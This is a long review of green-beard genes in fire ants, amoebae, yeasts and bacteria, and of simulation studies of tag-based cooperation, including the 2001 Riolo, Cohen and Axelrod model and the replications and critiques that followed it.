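Colonies of the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, have either a single egg-laying queen or several, sometimes dozens. In the 1990s the entomologist Kenneth Ross found that the two kinds of colony differ in a gene called Gp-9, which has two main versions, B and b. In single-queen colonies, all the ants have only B. Multi-queen colonies always contain some ants with b, and in the United States, where the species is an invader, their egg-laying queens have one copy of each version.

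Workers maintain this pattern by killing queens. In 1998 Ross and Laurent Keller reported that workers with b recognise whether a queen also carries it and kill her if she does not. *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene* (Ross and Shoemaker, 2018) reports that when experimenters put a queen without b into a multi-queen colony, workers with b lead the attack and workers without it are under-represented among the attackers. The two kinds of worker live in the same nest and may be sisters, so the colony's food or shared smell cannot easily explain why one kind attacks more.

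The attackers can be a minority of the colony's workers. *Fire ant social chromosomes* (Pracana, Levantis and colleagues, 2017) reports that a colony kills egg-laying BB queens and accepts dozens of Bb queens once more than about 20% of its workers carry b. *Current Status of a Model System* (Gotzek and Ross, 2009) puts the threshold at 10–15%.

The marker is a smell, probably from waxy hydrocarbons on the queen's body, which differ between BB and Bb queens. In Gardner and West's terms, b is a facultative harming green beard, because workers with b recognise the scent and kill queens without b. Workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring of their own by attacking. Copies of their b gene reach the next generation only through queens, and killing a BB queen leaves more of the colony's care for queens with b.

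The b version cannot replace B entirely, because queens with two copies of b die before they can reproduce. Every egg-laying queen in these multi-queen colonies therefore has one B to pass on, and about half her eggs should receive it. Ross and Shoemaker genotyped 3,512 embryos from 101 queens to test whether b gets into more than half of the eggs. Some families had an excess of b, but about as many had an excess of B, so neither version gained overall and new non-carriers keep appearing.

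The b version also harms ants with a single copy, impairing the reproduction of Bb queens and lowering the sperm counts of males, so it needs some advantage to persist. Killing BB queens could provide that advantage, but there may be others. Ross and Shoemaker cite evidence that b is about 50% over-represented among female brood that develop into queens, compared with those that develop into workers.

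### One gene or five hundred

Mapping showed that Gp-9, which for years looked like the green-beard gene itself, is part of a block of hundreds of genes that ants almost always inherit together. The block is about 13 million base pairs long and makes up some 60% of its chromosome. Cohanim, Amsalem and colleagues (2018) count 504 protein-coding genes in it in *Evolution of Olfactory Functions on the Fire Ant Social Chromosome*. Pracana and colleagues estimate that the full length could be between 19.4 and 31.5 million base pairs, since parts of the genome were still unassembled.

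Inversions, stretches of DNA in reverse order, help prevent the b and B versions of the block from exchanging genes. Biologists call such a block a supergene, the word Hamilton used for the cluster he imagined. The discovery supports his idea that linked genes could act together as a green beard, but it weakens the case that Gp-9 itself is the green-beard gene, because hundreds of other genes also have versions that occur only in multi-queen colonies.

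Leal and Ishida (2008) concluded in *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* that Gp-9 probably does not do the smelling. It had seemed a natural candidate because it encodes an odorant-binding protein, a type that insects often use to carry smells to their receptors. But they found large amounts of the protein in the ants' blood and no sign that it was specific to the antennae. A different protein occurred only in the last two segments of the antennae, which carry the organs of smell.

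They also reported that three of their four multi-queen colonies had no b protein at all, which would have broken the link between b and colony type. Gotzek and Ross responded with 15 studies covering 1,259 multi-queen colonies of five fire ant species, in which every colony had b or a related version. They blamed the missing protein on flawed sampling and laboratory procedure, and the evidence strongly supports them on this point. They agreed, though, that the protein is in the blood. It could still affect a queen's scent without helping a worker to smell it.

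Other genes in the block are plausible candidates. Pracana and colleagues found 23 genes for odorant-binding proteins in the fire ant's reference genome, nine of them in the block, and Gp-9 showed the strongest signs of selection. Cohanim and colleagues found a cluster of 23 genes for odorant receptors, which nerve cells use to detect smells. Two of these genes are missing from the b version, so a Bb worker has one copy of each, while a BB worker has two. Having fewer copies might change how a Bb worker responds to a queen's scent, but neither study shows which gene produces the scent or the attack.

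The fire ant still counts as an example despite this uncertainty, because a green beard can consist of several tightly linked genes. But a falsebeard could arise more easily if separate genes control scent and attack, since an exchange of DNA could then produce queens that smell of b but whose worker daughters spare BB queens. Ross and Shoemaker found low levels of recombination within the block, so such exchanges are possible. It is unclear whether falsebeard ants occur in nature.

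### Amoebae that share a stalk

When the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* runs out of food, several thousand cells gather into a slug, which crawls away and becomes a fruiting body. About 80% of the cells become spores, and the other 20% die forming the stalk that holds the spores up. If two strains share a fruiting body, each can produce more spores if the other supplies more of the stalk cells.

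In 2003 David Queller and colleagues proposed that the gene csA is a green beard. It encodes a protein on the cell surface that makes cells stick together as they gather. The protein is thus both the marker and the means of recognition, and the cells that help do so by dying in the stalk. Cells without csA can cheat on carriers, but they are not falsebeards, because they have lost the marker as well. The main objection is that csA does not vary in nature. All the strains have it, so cells cannot use it to tell strains apart. Gardner and West would expect this of a green beard that has reached fixation, so csA may once have spread as one, even though it doesn't work as a marker now.

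Two neighbouring genes, tgrB1 and tgrC1, vary greatly. In *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017) studied 20 strains from one locality in North Carolina and found 18 versions of each gene. "Polychromatic" means that the green beard has many versions, or "colours", and cells cooperate with those whose version matches their own.

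To find out which strains would cooperate, the researchers dyed the cells of one strain, mixed them with equal numbers from another, and left them to develop on wet sand. They then counted the dyed and undyed spores in each fruiting body. Each body contains roughly half of each strain if the two mix freely, while most bodies contain mainly one strain if they separate. In 167 of 207 mixtures, the strains separated more than a strain mixed with itself does. Separation in those mixtures ranged from about 18%, the cutoff for counting a mixture as separated, to 100%.

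Genetic distance across the whole genome did not predict separation. The correlation was only 0.09, which chance could easily produce. This is evidence against ordinary kin recognition, in which cells would avoid genetically distant strains. Gruenheit and colleagues then tested 6,532 variable genes one by one, and tgrB1 and tgrC1 had the two strongest correlations with separation. The correlation for the two genes combined was 0.49, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

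Some of the rest may come from how tightly particular versions of the two proteins bind. The researchers made both proteins from four of the strains and tested them in pairs. Strains separated more when their proteins bound more weakly, with a correlation of −0.98, though this was based on only six pairs.

The researchers also tested strains that separate on sand by putting them on agar, a laboratory jelly, where they mix. Slugs formed from these mixtures crawled less far than the average of the two strains on their own, while strains that normally mix showed no such loss. Matching therefore helps cells avoid bad partners, but this doesn't show that matching cells sacrifice anything for each other.

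### Making altruists and falsebeards in the laboratory

In 2024, *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* provided more direct evidence of sacrifice. The tgrB1 gene encodes a receptor that detects the marker, a protein encoded by tgrC1. The researchers made one mutant with a permanently active receptor and another with no receptor, then mixed each with an equal number of normal cells.

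Mutants with the active receptor gathered in the parts of the slug that become the stalk. Normal cells mixed with them produced about 24% more spores than normal cells did alone, or 33% more with a second mutation of the same type. The mutants therefore behaved like altruists, but their own spore production did not fall significantly, so this half of the experiment shows a benefit to the normal cells more clearly than a loss to the mutants. The researchers suggest that the mixture may have drawn in cells that would otherwise have become neither spores nor stalk.

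The loss of spores is clearer in the experiment with the receptorless mutants. They produced fewer than 200,000 spores on their own but 1.4 million with normal partners. The normal cells became the main contributors to the stalk, and their spore production fell by 24%. Cells with the active receptor lost even more when mixed with the receptorless mutants, dropping from 4.9 million spores to 3.1 million.

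The receptorless mutants are falsebeards in the strict sense, since they still display the tgrC1 marker but avoid the stalk. To test whether the marker let them join normal cells, the researchers used two versions of it, from strains AX4 and QS31. Mutants with the AX4 marker cheated on normal AX4-type cells but not on QS31-type cells, and mutants with the QS31 marker did the reverse.

These falsebeards are less dangerous than those in the donation game. Even in an equal mixture, they produce no more than half of the spores, so their share would not grow. However, the experiments covered only one round of development, so they did not track the mutants' share over generations.

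A cell whose own tgrB1 and tgrC1 do not match fails to develop normally, much as if one of the genes were missing. A strain that swapped its marker for another strain's would therefore have a high faking cost k whenever it developed alone. It might avoid this cost by keeping its own pair of genes and adding a complete second pair. Strains that researchers have given two different pairs develop well and cooperate with cells of both types.

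### Sticky yeast

Many yeasts protect themselves by sticking together in clumps, or flocs. In baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, one of the genes responsible is FLO1, which Smukalla and colleagues proposed as a green beard in 2008. Its product, Flo1, is a surface protein that serves as both the marker and the means of sticking. Cells in the floc are better at surviving alcohol and oxidative stress. Carriers use resources to make the protein, and those on the outside of the floc also shield the cells inside.

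Fisher and Regenberg (2019), in *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, explain that Flo1 binds mannose, a sugar on the surface of all yeast cells. A cell that does not make Flo1 can therefore join a floc and be protected without spending resources on the protein. Such a cell gets in because recognition is poor. It isn't a falsebeard, because it doesn't have the marker.

Some recognition does occur, since cells with Flo1 stick more strongly to each other than to cells without it. This is probably because two carriers can each grip the other's sugars, whereas when a carrier meets a non-carrier, only the carrier grips. That preference might keep most of the benefit among carriers, but non-producers remain a threat. Fisher and Regenberg cite evidence that broken copies of FLO5, a closely related gene, can spread through natural yeast populations.

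Baker's yeast also has a more selective adhesive, Flo11, which sticks to Flo11 on other cells. Oppler, Parrish and Murphy (2019), in *Variation at an adhesin locus suggests sociality in natural populations*, looked for signs of recognition in the gene from 78 strains. In the parts of the protein thought to touch other cells, amino acid changes had accumulated about 4.6 times as fast as silent changes to the DNA. The ratio was 0.5 in the rest of the non-repetitive sequence. This suggests that selection has favoured diversity where recognition would occur. But better recognition alone does not make Flo11 a green beard, because many Flo11 groups form when daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, so their members are already close kin.

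### The gsf2 experiments

Fission yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, has no FLO1, and its clumps depend on an unrelated gene, gsf2. In *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, Wu and Han (2026) compared a strain without gsf2 to an otherwise nearly identical strain in which they could switch the gene on by leaving the vitamin thiamine out of the growth medium.

Under ordinary conditions, cells with gsf2 switched on grew more slowly than cells without it. In mild acid, the cells with gsf2 switched on grew faster and reached a higher density. More of them also survived two hours in strong acid, hydrogen peroxide or alcohol. In unmodified yeast, acid switches the gene on, so carriers do much of their clumping when it is useful.

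Wu and Han then mixed equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers. The proportions stayed at about one to one with the gene off, but with it on, carriers made up more than 80% of the cells in the clumps after 36 hours and less than 20% of those floating free. They had separated the clumps from the floating cells every 12 hours and moved them to fresh medium, so the separation might have been weaker after a single round.

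A second mixture had 100 carriers for every non-carrier, to test whether rare cheats could invade. The non-carriers became even rarer in acid and stayed at around 1% under ordinary conditions, so they did not invade during the experiment. The second result is a little puzzling, because non-carriers grow faster under ordinary conditions when each strain is alone and might have been expected to gain ground.

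The non-carriers did some harm. Wu and Han compared the density of carriers in an equal mixture with their density in a culture of carriers only, both in mild acid. The mixture started with half as many carriers as the pure culture, so it should still have had about half as many if the non-carriers were harmless. The density was significantly lower than that at 36, 60 and 72 hours. Wu and Han think the non-carriers competed for resources without the burden of carrying gsf2. Alternatively, carriers in the mixture may have been less well protected because they had fewer partners to clump with. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

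Like the csA and FLO1 cheats, these cheats lack the marker, so they are not falsebeards. Wu and Han argue that true falsebeards would be hard to produce because gsf2 provides the marker, the recognition and the response.

Recognition by gsf2 is imperfect for much the same reason as with FLO1. The protein binds galactose, another sugar on cell surfaces, and non-carriers presumably have it too. Microscopy showed many non-carriers inside clumps of unmodified carriers. In mixtures with the engineered carriers, a large share of the non-carriers stayed outside the clumps. The 80% figure comes from the engineered strain, so it may overstate how well wild carriers keep others out.

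Unlike csA, gsf2 varies in nature. Eight of 36 strains from around the world had a broken copy. In the others, the protein differed greatly in length because certain segments were repeated different numbers of times, one of them between 5 and 35 times. Wu and Han tested two laboratory strains with 16 and 34 copies of that segment. The 16-copy cells came to dominate the clumps when the two were mixed, and they also survived acid better. Wu and Han call gsf2 a "gradient" green beard because carriers differ in how strongly they clump and how much protection they get.

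FLO1 and gsf2 have no detectable sequence similarity, and the two yeasts diverged some 330 to 420 million years ago. Clumping genes of this kind have therefore evolved at least twice.

### Bacteria that match or poison

*Proteus mirabilis*, a bacterium that moves across surfaces in swarms, has a system that resembles the amoeba's. Two of its genes, idsD and idsE, produce proteins that bind to each other, and differences in those proteins help explain how particular strains interact when they swarm. Gruenheit and colleagues list the pair as a possible helping green beard, but add that nobody had established how many versions exist, so it was unclear how finely the system could distinguish partners. The evidence for recognition is stronger than the evidence for altruism, which would have to show that a cell reduces its own survival or reproduction by helping another.

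Bacteriocins are toxins that bacteria use against other bacteria, and their genes fit the obligate harming type of green-beard gene. Carriers inherit genes for making a toxin together with genes for immunity to it, and the immunity acts as the marker. Making the toxin lowers the producer's fitness, and the toxin poisons susceptible cells. These systems come in many versions, and a single strain often makes several toxins, so a cell immune to one may still be poisoned by another.

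A mutation that disabled only the toxin gene would produce a falsebeard. This cell would use no resources making the toxin but would still benefit when its neighbours poisoned their competitors.

### Which cases qualify

Lists of green-beard genes have grown partly because biologists apply the label loosely. Gruenheit and colleagues mention further candidates in a mould, a sea squirt and the immune genes of vertebrates, but say that these meet only some of the criteria. In 2019 Philip Madgwick, Laurence Belcher and Jason Wolf reviewed the field in *Greenbeard Genes: Theory and Reality*, which Madgwick included in his doctoral thesis, *Evolution of conditional cooperation* (2019). In the thesis, Madgwick argues that biologists have been too quick to dismiss help that depends on the partner, partly because they had little evidence for it and no plausible mechanism.

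The 2024 amoeba study draws on that review for its test of a green beard. There must be a perceptible marker unusual enough to distinguish some individuals from others, a specific means of recognising it, and altruism towards those who show it. The study cites the review in rejecting csA as a green beard because it does not vary, and in describing the evidence for altruism in the tgrB1–tgrC1 system before the new experiments as only indirect.

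The table applies the three requirements to the main cases. Only the judgements on csA and tgrB1–tgrC1 come from the review or the amoeba study.

| Case | Does the marker distinguish individuals? | Is recognition specific? | Is there costly help or harm? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire ant supergene** | Yes | Yes, by scent | Workers kill queens | Passes if harming counts |
| **csA** | Not in nature | Carriers stick together | Some cells die in the stalk | Falls short |
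| **tgrB1–tgrC1** | Yes, with many versions | Yes, by matching proteins | Normal cells lose spores to cheats | Passes |
| **FLO1** | Partly | Weak, since it binds a common sugar | Producers protect others in the floc | Doubtful |
| **gsf2** | Yes | Partial | Slower growth, better survival in acid | Probably passes |
| **Bacteriocins** | Yes | Yes, through immunity | Producers poison others | Passes if harming counts |

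The strictest reading requires altruism, which excludes the fire ant and the bacteriocins and leaves only tgrB1–tgrC1. That seems too narrow, because Hamilton allowed for harm to those without the marker, and the fire ant is one of the few cases in which carriers and non-carriers coexist in nature and treat the same individual differently. Whether FLO1 qualifies is harder to settle by definition. It depends on whether carriers get enough of the benefit, which requires measuring how many non-producers join the floc.

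## The 2001 simulation of cooperation without reciprocity, and its critics

Unlike a hat of a particular colour, the marker proteins of amoebae and yeast also hold cells together, so they help to produce the cooperation they signal. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, used a computer simulation to argue that even an arbitrary mark can support cooperation among strangers. Their agents had no memory, reputations or fixed neighbours. Within a year, critics objected that the agents also could not refuse help to others with exactly the same mark.

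### The algorithm

The simulated population has 100 agents. Each has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance, which is the greatest difference between tags at which it still helps. Both start at random values between 0 and 1. Each generation then has four steps:

1. Every agent gets P chances to help, each time with another agent chosen at random. Riolo and colleagues call these chances pairings, and their main version has three.
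2. The agent helps if the difference between the two tags is no greater than its own tolerance. Helping costs it c = 0.1 and gives the other agent b = 1.
3. The program compares each agent's total payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and whichever did better gets an offspring. The most successful agent has two offspring on average and the least successful has none.
4. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and tolerance, with some mutation. One in ten gets a new random tag. One in ten, chosen separately, has its tolerance shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. If this takes the tolerance below zero, the program resets it to zero.

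Riolo and colleagues did 30 runs of 30,000 generations each for every setting. The last two steps can also represent learning, in which an agent copies the tag and tolerance of a more successful one.

### One generation with four agents

Suppose there are only four agents, and each gets one chance to help each of the others.

| Agent | Tag | Tolerance | Helps | Receives help from | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
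| **A** | 0.40 | 0.05 | B and C | B | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.42 | 0.03 | A and C | A | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| **C** | 0.43 | 0.005 | nobody | A and B | 2 |
| **D** | 0.80 | 0.10 | nobody | nobody | 0 |

Agents help in 4 of the 12 meetings. C does best because its tag is close enough to A's and B's for them to help it, but its tolerance is too small for it to help them.

If the program now compares A with C, B with D, C with A, and D with C, the winners are C, B, C and C. Without mutation, the next generation has three copies of C and one of B. C got ahead by exploiting its neighbours, but its copies have identical tags, so they help each other. B helps all three of them and gets nothing back. Each copy of C therefore gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, B gets −0.3, and agents help in 9 of the 12 meetings. B now loses every comparison, so the third generation consists of four copies of C, which help in all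 12 meetings and get 2.7 each.

### How often agents helped

Agents in the full simulation helped in 2.1% of meetings with one pairing, 4.3% with two, 73.6% with three, 76.8% with four and 79.2% with ten. More pairings give agents with similar tags more chances to find each other.

Tag mutation explains why the rate levels off near 79%. Suppose one group of agents shares a tag and always does better than everyone else. A tenth of all offspring still get new tags, and a few outsiders reproduce because the program happens to compare them with other outsiders. Under these assumptions, the group settles at eight ninths of the population, so both agents in a meeting belong to it 79% of the time.

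The cost of helping made almost no difference up to 0.3, where the rate was still 73.5%. The rate then fell to 60.1% at a cost of 0.4, 24.7% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6. It changed little at low costs because only the order of the payoffs matters in the third step. At a cost of 0.3, helping three times costs 0.9, which is less than the 1 an agent gains by receiving help once. An agent that receives more help therefore always beats one that receives less, however much either gives. At 0.4, helping three times costs 1.2, so an agent that receives more help can still lose if it also gives more.

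The donation rate with a single pairing also rose from 2.1% to 49% under a different copying rule, in which agents copied a more successful agent with a probability proportional to its lead.

### The recurring collapses

The average difference between two random tags is one third, and tolerances start anywhere from 0 to 1, so agents help in about two thirds of meetings at first. The most tolerant agents lose the most by helping, and less tolerant ones soon replace them. In the run that Riolo and colleagues describe, average tolerance had fallen to 0.020 by generation 70, and agents were helping in 43% of meetings. By then, chance had produced a few small groups with similar tags, whose members prospered by helping each other. One such group grows into a dominant cluster of 75–80% of the population, and the rate of helping recovers.

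Most members of a dominant cluster have the same tag, so a wider tolerance lowers their fitness very little. Since tolerance can't go below zero, mutation tends to push it up. It averages 0.010 when a cluster first becomes dominant and 0.027 by the end. At 0.027, members help anyone whose tag falls in a band 0.054 wide. About ten offspring per generation get new tags, so roughly every second generation one of these tags falls in that band. If that offspring's tolerance is too small to include the cluster's tag, it is in the same position as C, receiving help from most of the population and giving almost none.

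The newcomer's descendants multiply and help each other but not the old cluster, so helping becomes much less common until they replace it. In the run described, this happened at generations 226 and 356. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) solved a simplified version of the model to find the cause of these "tides of tolerance".

Within ten generations of a cluster becoming dominant, 97% of its members have exactly the same tag. Most of them inherited it from the same founder, and Riolo and colleagues accepted that common descent strongly influences whether cooperation lasts.

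### Agents that could not refuse

An agent's tolerance could not be lower than zero, the difference between two identical tags, so agents with the same tag had to help each other. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, argued that Riolo and colleagues had built cooperation into the model in this way. Even the least tolerant agent wasn't a true defector, and once a cluster had formed, nearly all of its members had to help.

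They reran the simulation with tolerance allowed to fall to minus one millionth. An agent with a negative tolerance helps nobody. They set the limit so close to zero that any upward mutation would make such an agent willing to help again. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in an average of 1.48% of meetings, compared with 73.6% in the original simulation.

The four copies of C show why. If one of them stops helping, it receives 3 and loses nothing. The others each receive 2 and lose 0.3 by helping, for a net 1.7. The refuser's offspring inherit both its tag and its refusal to help, and spread until nobody helps.

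Refusers would also appear often. In a cluster whose members all have a tolerance of 0.01, about one tolerance mutation in six takes an agent below zero. Since a tenth of offspring have a tolerance mutation, a population of 100 would produce one or two refusers in every generation. The dominant cluster in the original run lasted for 130 generations between collapses.

Refusers are falsebeards, agents that have kept the marker but lost the helping behaviour. They could not arise in the original program. Roberts and Sherratt saw the original result as a form of kin selection, in which agents that shared a tag also shared the rule of helping each other. Once agents could refuse, the tag no longer reliably predicted whether its bearer would help.

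### The reply

Riolo and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They agreed that agents with identical tags always helped each other in their model, and they got the same result as their critics when they repeated the modified simulation. But they thought that its mutations were too strongly biased towards refusal. They reported that cooperation could still emerge with a weaker bias, or when a separate on-off trait determined whether an agent ever helped. They published no donation rates for either version, so it's unclear how much cooperation remained.

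They mainly argued that the stability of one group is different from the rate of cooperation in the whole population. Refusers can invade any group, but a new group with a different tag may become dominant as the old one dies off. This argument is sound in principle, and Wiseman and Yilankaya's secret handshakes, which fakers ruin and newcomers replace, work in much the same way. But it supports the tag model only if new cooperative groups form fast enough to make up for those that refusers ruin, and at the original mutation rates they did not.

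The reply also denied that cooperation was built into the model, because even the original version produced little cooperation when there were few pairings or when helpers gave up a lot. This is evidence that compulsory help among identical agents was not sufficient for cooperation, whereas Roberts and Sherratt had found that such help was necessary at the original settings.

### Two replications

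Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, tested the model with two independently written new versions. Both matched the published results with three or more pairings. With two pairings, both gave a donation rate of 42.6%, whereas Riolo and colleagues had reported 4.3%.

The discrepancy came from how ties were settled. The original paper stated that the agent with the higher score reproduces, but not what happens when the scores are equal. Edmonds and Hales matched the published figures when they let the agent whose turn it was keep its place after a tie. With a coin toss, the rate of helping at two pairings was about ten times higher. Ties are common when few agents help, since most payoffs are then zero. A coin toss probably raises the rate because it lets some tags become common by luck, and agents that share a tag then help each other.

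They went on to change other details, with these donation rates:

| Version | 1 pairing | 2 pairings | 3 pairings | 10 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published results** | 2.1% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| **Current agent survives ties** | 2.1% | 4.4% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| **Coin toss for ties** | 5.1% | 42.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| **Help only if difference is strictly below tolerance** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
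| **Tolerance fixed at zero, coin toss** | 3.1% | 65.4% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| **Tolerance fixed at zero, current agent survives ties** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| **Slight noise in inherited tags, coin toss** | 3.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

In the strict version, an agent helps only if the difference between tags is less than its tolerance, rather than less than or equal to it. An agent with zero tolerance can then refuse everyone, including agents with its own tag. This changes only one comparison sign in the program, but it eliminated cooperation at every number of pairings and every cost that Edmonds and Hales tried.

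When tolerance is fixed at zero, agents help only those with identical tags. With ties broken by a coin toss, cooperation was about as common as before, and with two pairings it was considerably more common. Tolerance of similar but different tags therefore contributed nothing to the high donation rates. Edmonds and Hales also counted who helped whom in the ordinary version and found that almost no help went to agents with a different tag.

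When tolerance was zero, the rule for breaking ties could determine whether cooperation started. Random tags are almost never identical, so at first no agent helps another and every payoff is zero. If the current agent survives every tie, no agent gets copied and no group with a shared tag can form.

The most damaging result for the original interpretation came from adding a little noise to tags as offspring inherited them, so that parents and offspring had very similar but not identical tags. With three pairings and a coin toss, cooperation fell from 73.7% to 4.0%, although it should have survived if similarity were enough. Agents no longer had to help their closest relatives, so less tolerant agents could exploit more tolerant ones even within a family.

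### When refusal is possible

Edmonds and Hales concluded that compulsory help among agents with identical tags can establish cooperation, provided that groups can copy their tags exactly. The evidence supports this conclusion, which is much narrower than the original claim about similarity. The model shows that agents need no memory or reputation to cooperate if something else ensures that they help others with the same tag, but it doesn't show that a shared tag can ensure this by itself. In the published versions that let agents refuse to help but changed nothing else, cooperation almost disappeared.

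Tags may still help in populations with true defectors under other conditions. Spector, Klein and Perry (2004), in *Tags and the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Environments*, objected that sharing was the only behaviour in the original model and that recipients gained ten times what givers lost. They simulated flying agents that competed for food and could give energy to others nearby. The recipient gained only as much energy as the giver lost. Evolving programs controlled the agents, so an agent could survive without sharing.

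In 1,365 runs, an average of 21.0% of agents shared at least once when they could recognise each other by tags, compared with 12.1% when they had no means of recognition. The figure was 27.3% when they could compare each other's program code. Agents in all three conditions moved through the same kind of space, so space alone doesn't explain the advantage of tags. However, the measure counts an agent that shared once in its life the same as one that shared constantly, so it is a poor guide to how much help the tags produced.

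*Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) reports that work after the 2001 simulation found that cooperation can predominate even when agents with the same tag are free to refuse to cooperate with each other, as long as tags mutate faster than strategies.

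## Many markers: diversity, mutation and cycles

In the tolerance model, agents that could refuse to help ended cooperation within each group that shared a tag, and new cooperative groups formed too slowly to replace the ones lost. A single tag is just as vulnerable in other models, but cooperators can sometimes move to a new tag before defectors catch up. This depends on how many tags there are and how often tags change compared with behaviour.

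### One turn of the cycle

Hales, who later helped replicate the tolerance model, simulated such a population in 2000. His tags were discrete, so two tags either matched or did not. Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that agents with different tags did not play each other and that cooperation flourished when there were many tags.

Traulsen and Nowak show the cycle in a population of 50, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Tags are colours. Cooperators help anyone of their own colour, and defectors help nobody. At each time step, one individual compares its payoff with another's and may copy both its colour and its behaviour. Occasionally an individual switches to a random colour and behaviour instead. In one run, the following happened:

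1. Everyone was a red cooperator and averaged 0.5.
2. At about step 1,200, red defectors invaded. The first one received help from everybody and gave none, so others copied it until everyone was a red defector with a payoff of 0.
3. Mutation produced single blue cooperators. Each also got 0, because nobody shared its colour, so it had no advantage but lost nothing either.
4. Eventually chance produced a few blue cooperators at the same time. They helped each other, did better than the reds, and had taken over by about step 4,500.
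5. At about step 6,000, blue defectors invaded.

Defection lasted for about 3,300 steps, more than twice as long as either period of cooperation. The copying rule makes this likely. If payoffs are averages over the other 49 individuals, a lone red defector takes over a population of red cooperators about 41% of the time. A lone blue cooperator takes over a population of red defectors only about 7% of the time, though this is still more than the 2% expected by chance.

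*A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* describes a different cycle, in which all red and blue agents help their own colour and some help the other colour too. Without mutation, the population usually settles on one colour. The cycle starts when a few agents in each generation switch from helping only their own colour to helping everyone. Suppose b = 1, c = 0.1 and everyone is red. Reds get an average payoff of 0.9, while a blue newcomer that helps only blues gets 1 from every red that helps everyone. Blues can therefore invade once more than 90% of reds help everyone.

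The 2001 simulation had a similar bias, since half of all tolerance mutations raised tolerance and only 39.8% lowered it. Its groups collapsed because their members helped outsiders, whereas Traulsen and Nowak's red cooperators lost to red defectors.

In the minimal model, a population of reds that help only reds is an equilibrium, meaning nobody could gain by changing tag or behaviour. Cooperation among Traulsen and Nowak's reds is not an equilibrium, because any of them would gain by defecting. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) makes the same point about tags in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation persists only because the mix of tags and behaviours keeps changing.

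### How many tags cooperators need

Traulsen and Nowak worked out when cooperators are more common than defectors on average over a long period. Let u be the rate of mutations that change only behaviour, and v the rate of mutations that change behaviour and tag together. In a large population with weak selection and rare mutations, the condition is

b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

Some mutations turn cooperators with a red marker into defectors with the same marker, which can exploit the remaining red cooperators. Others can turn a red defector into a cooperator with a blue marker, which starts a new group.

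If every combination of tag and behaviour is equally likely to arise by mutation, the condition depends only on the number of tags, K. Competition between cooperators and defectors then involves different tags K − 1 times as often as it involves the same tag. When the tags are the same, a cooperator gets b − c from another cooperator and −c from a defector, while a defector gets b and 0. When the tags differ, a cooperator gets b − c from its own kind, and all the other payoffs are 0. Cooperators have the edge if they do better when both types are equally common. Adding up the payoffs, with those for different tags counted K − 1 times, gives K(b − c) − c > b, or

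b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

The benefit must be more than three times the cost with two tags, more than twice the cost with three, and more than 1.2 times the cost with 11. With very many tags, any benefit greater than the cost is enough.

Traulsen and Nowak think equal mutation rates are reasonable for culture. Someone who sees that cooperation among reds has failed might try cooperating as a blue, and a defector might later become blue just as easily. But García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that assuming equal rates can have a large effect. In both repeated games and the punishment of defectors, other plausible patterns of mutation led to less cooperation. They did not test tags, but the formula for K depends on the same assumption.

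In genetics, equal rates are less likely. If separate genes control tag and behaviour, changing both at once takes two mutations in the same offspring. With ten sites for the tag, one for behaviour, and a mutation rate of one in a thousand at each site, b/c would have to exceed about 200. A gene that affects both traits can lower this threshold. Suppose a mutation at any of ten sites changes an individual's behaviour. Then b/c has to exceed 1 if all ten sites also affect the tag, 3 if five do, and 19 if only one does.

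### Beard chromodynamics

In *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, Jansen and van Baalen (2006) put the tag and helping on separate genes but also gave the population a spatial structure. "Chromodynamics" refers to the changing mix of beard colours. Traulsen and Nowak report that many colours can coexist in this model, and that it produces a lot of cooperation even where spatial structure alone would produce none.

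According to McAvity and colleagues, cooperation in the model is fairly stable as long as offspring do not always inherit tag and behaviour together. This is surprising, because tight linkage protects a single green beard from losing its helping behaviour. With many colours, however, some looseness helps. If red defectors have spread through a neighbourhood, red cooperators whose offspring are always red cannot escape them. An occasional blue cooperator among the offspring can start a new group that the local defectors do not match.

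Gardner and West replied that this is kin recognition rather than a green beard. That fits the spatial model well, because neighbours with the same uncommon colour probably inherited both the colour and their behaviour from a recent common ancestor.

Traulsen and Nowak's results support the reply. They calculated that if separate genes control colour and cooperation, as in Jansen and van Baalen's model, cooperation in a well-mixed population with rare mutations would require a very large b/c, however many colours there were. Their argument weakens Jansen and van Baalen's claim about how common green beards could be, but not the finding that tags can help cooperation in a spatial population.

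McAvity and colleagues found that having more tags can also help cooperation when individuals do not compare others' tags with their own. They placed 40,000 individuals on a grid, where each played the donation game with its eight neighbours and had a separate rule for each tag it might see. When the cost of donating was below a quarter of the benefit, about 90% cooperated regardless of the number of tags. When the cost was more than half the benefit, cooperation disappeared with one, two or four tags. With eight tags, cooperation was high on average but varied greatly from run to run.

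### Using tags to withhold help

Spatial structure can support cooperation without tags, and tags may do harm in populations that have it. García, van Veelen and Traulsen pointed out in *Evil green beards* (2014) that individuals in structured populations can also use tags to withhold help.

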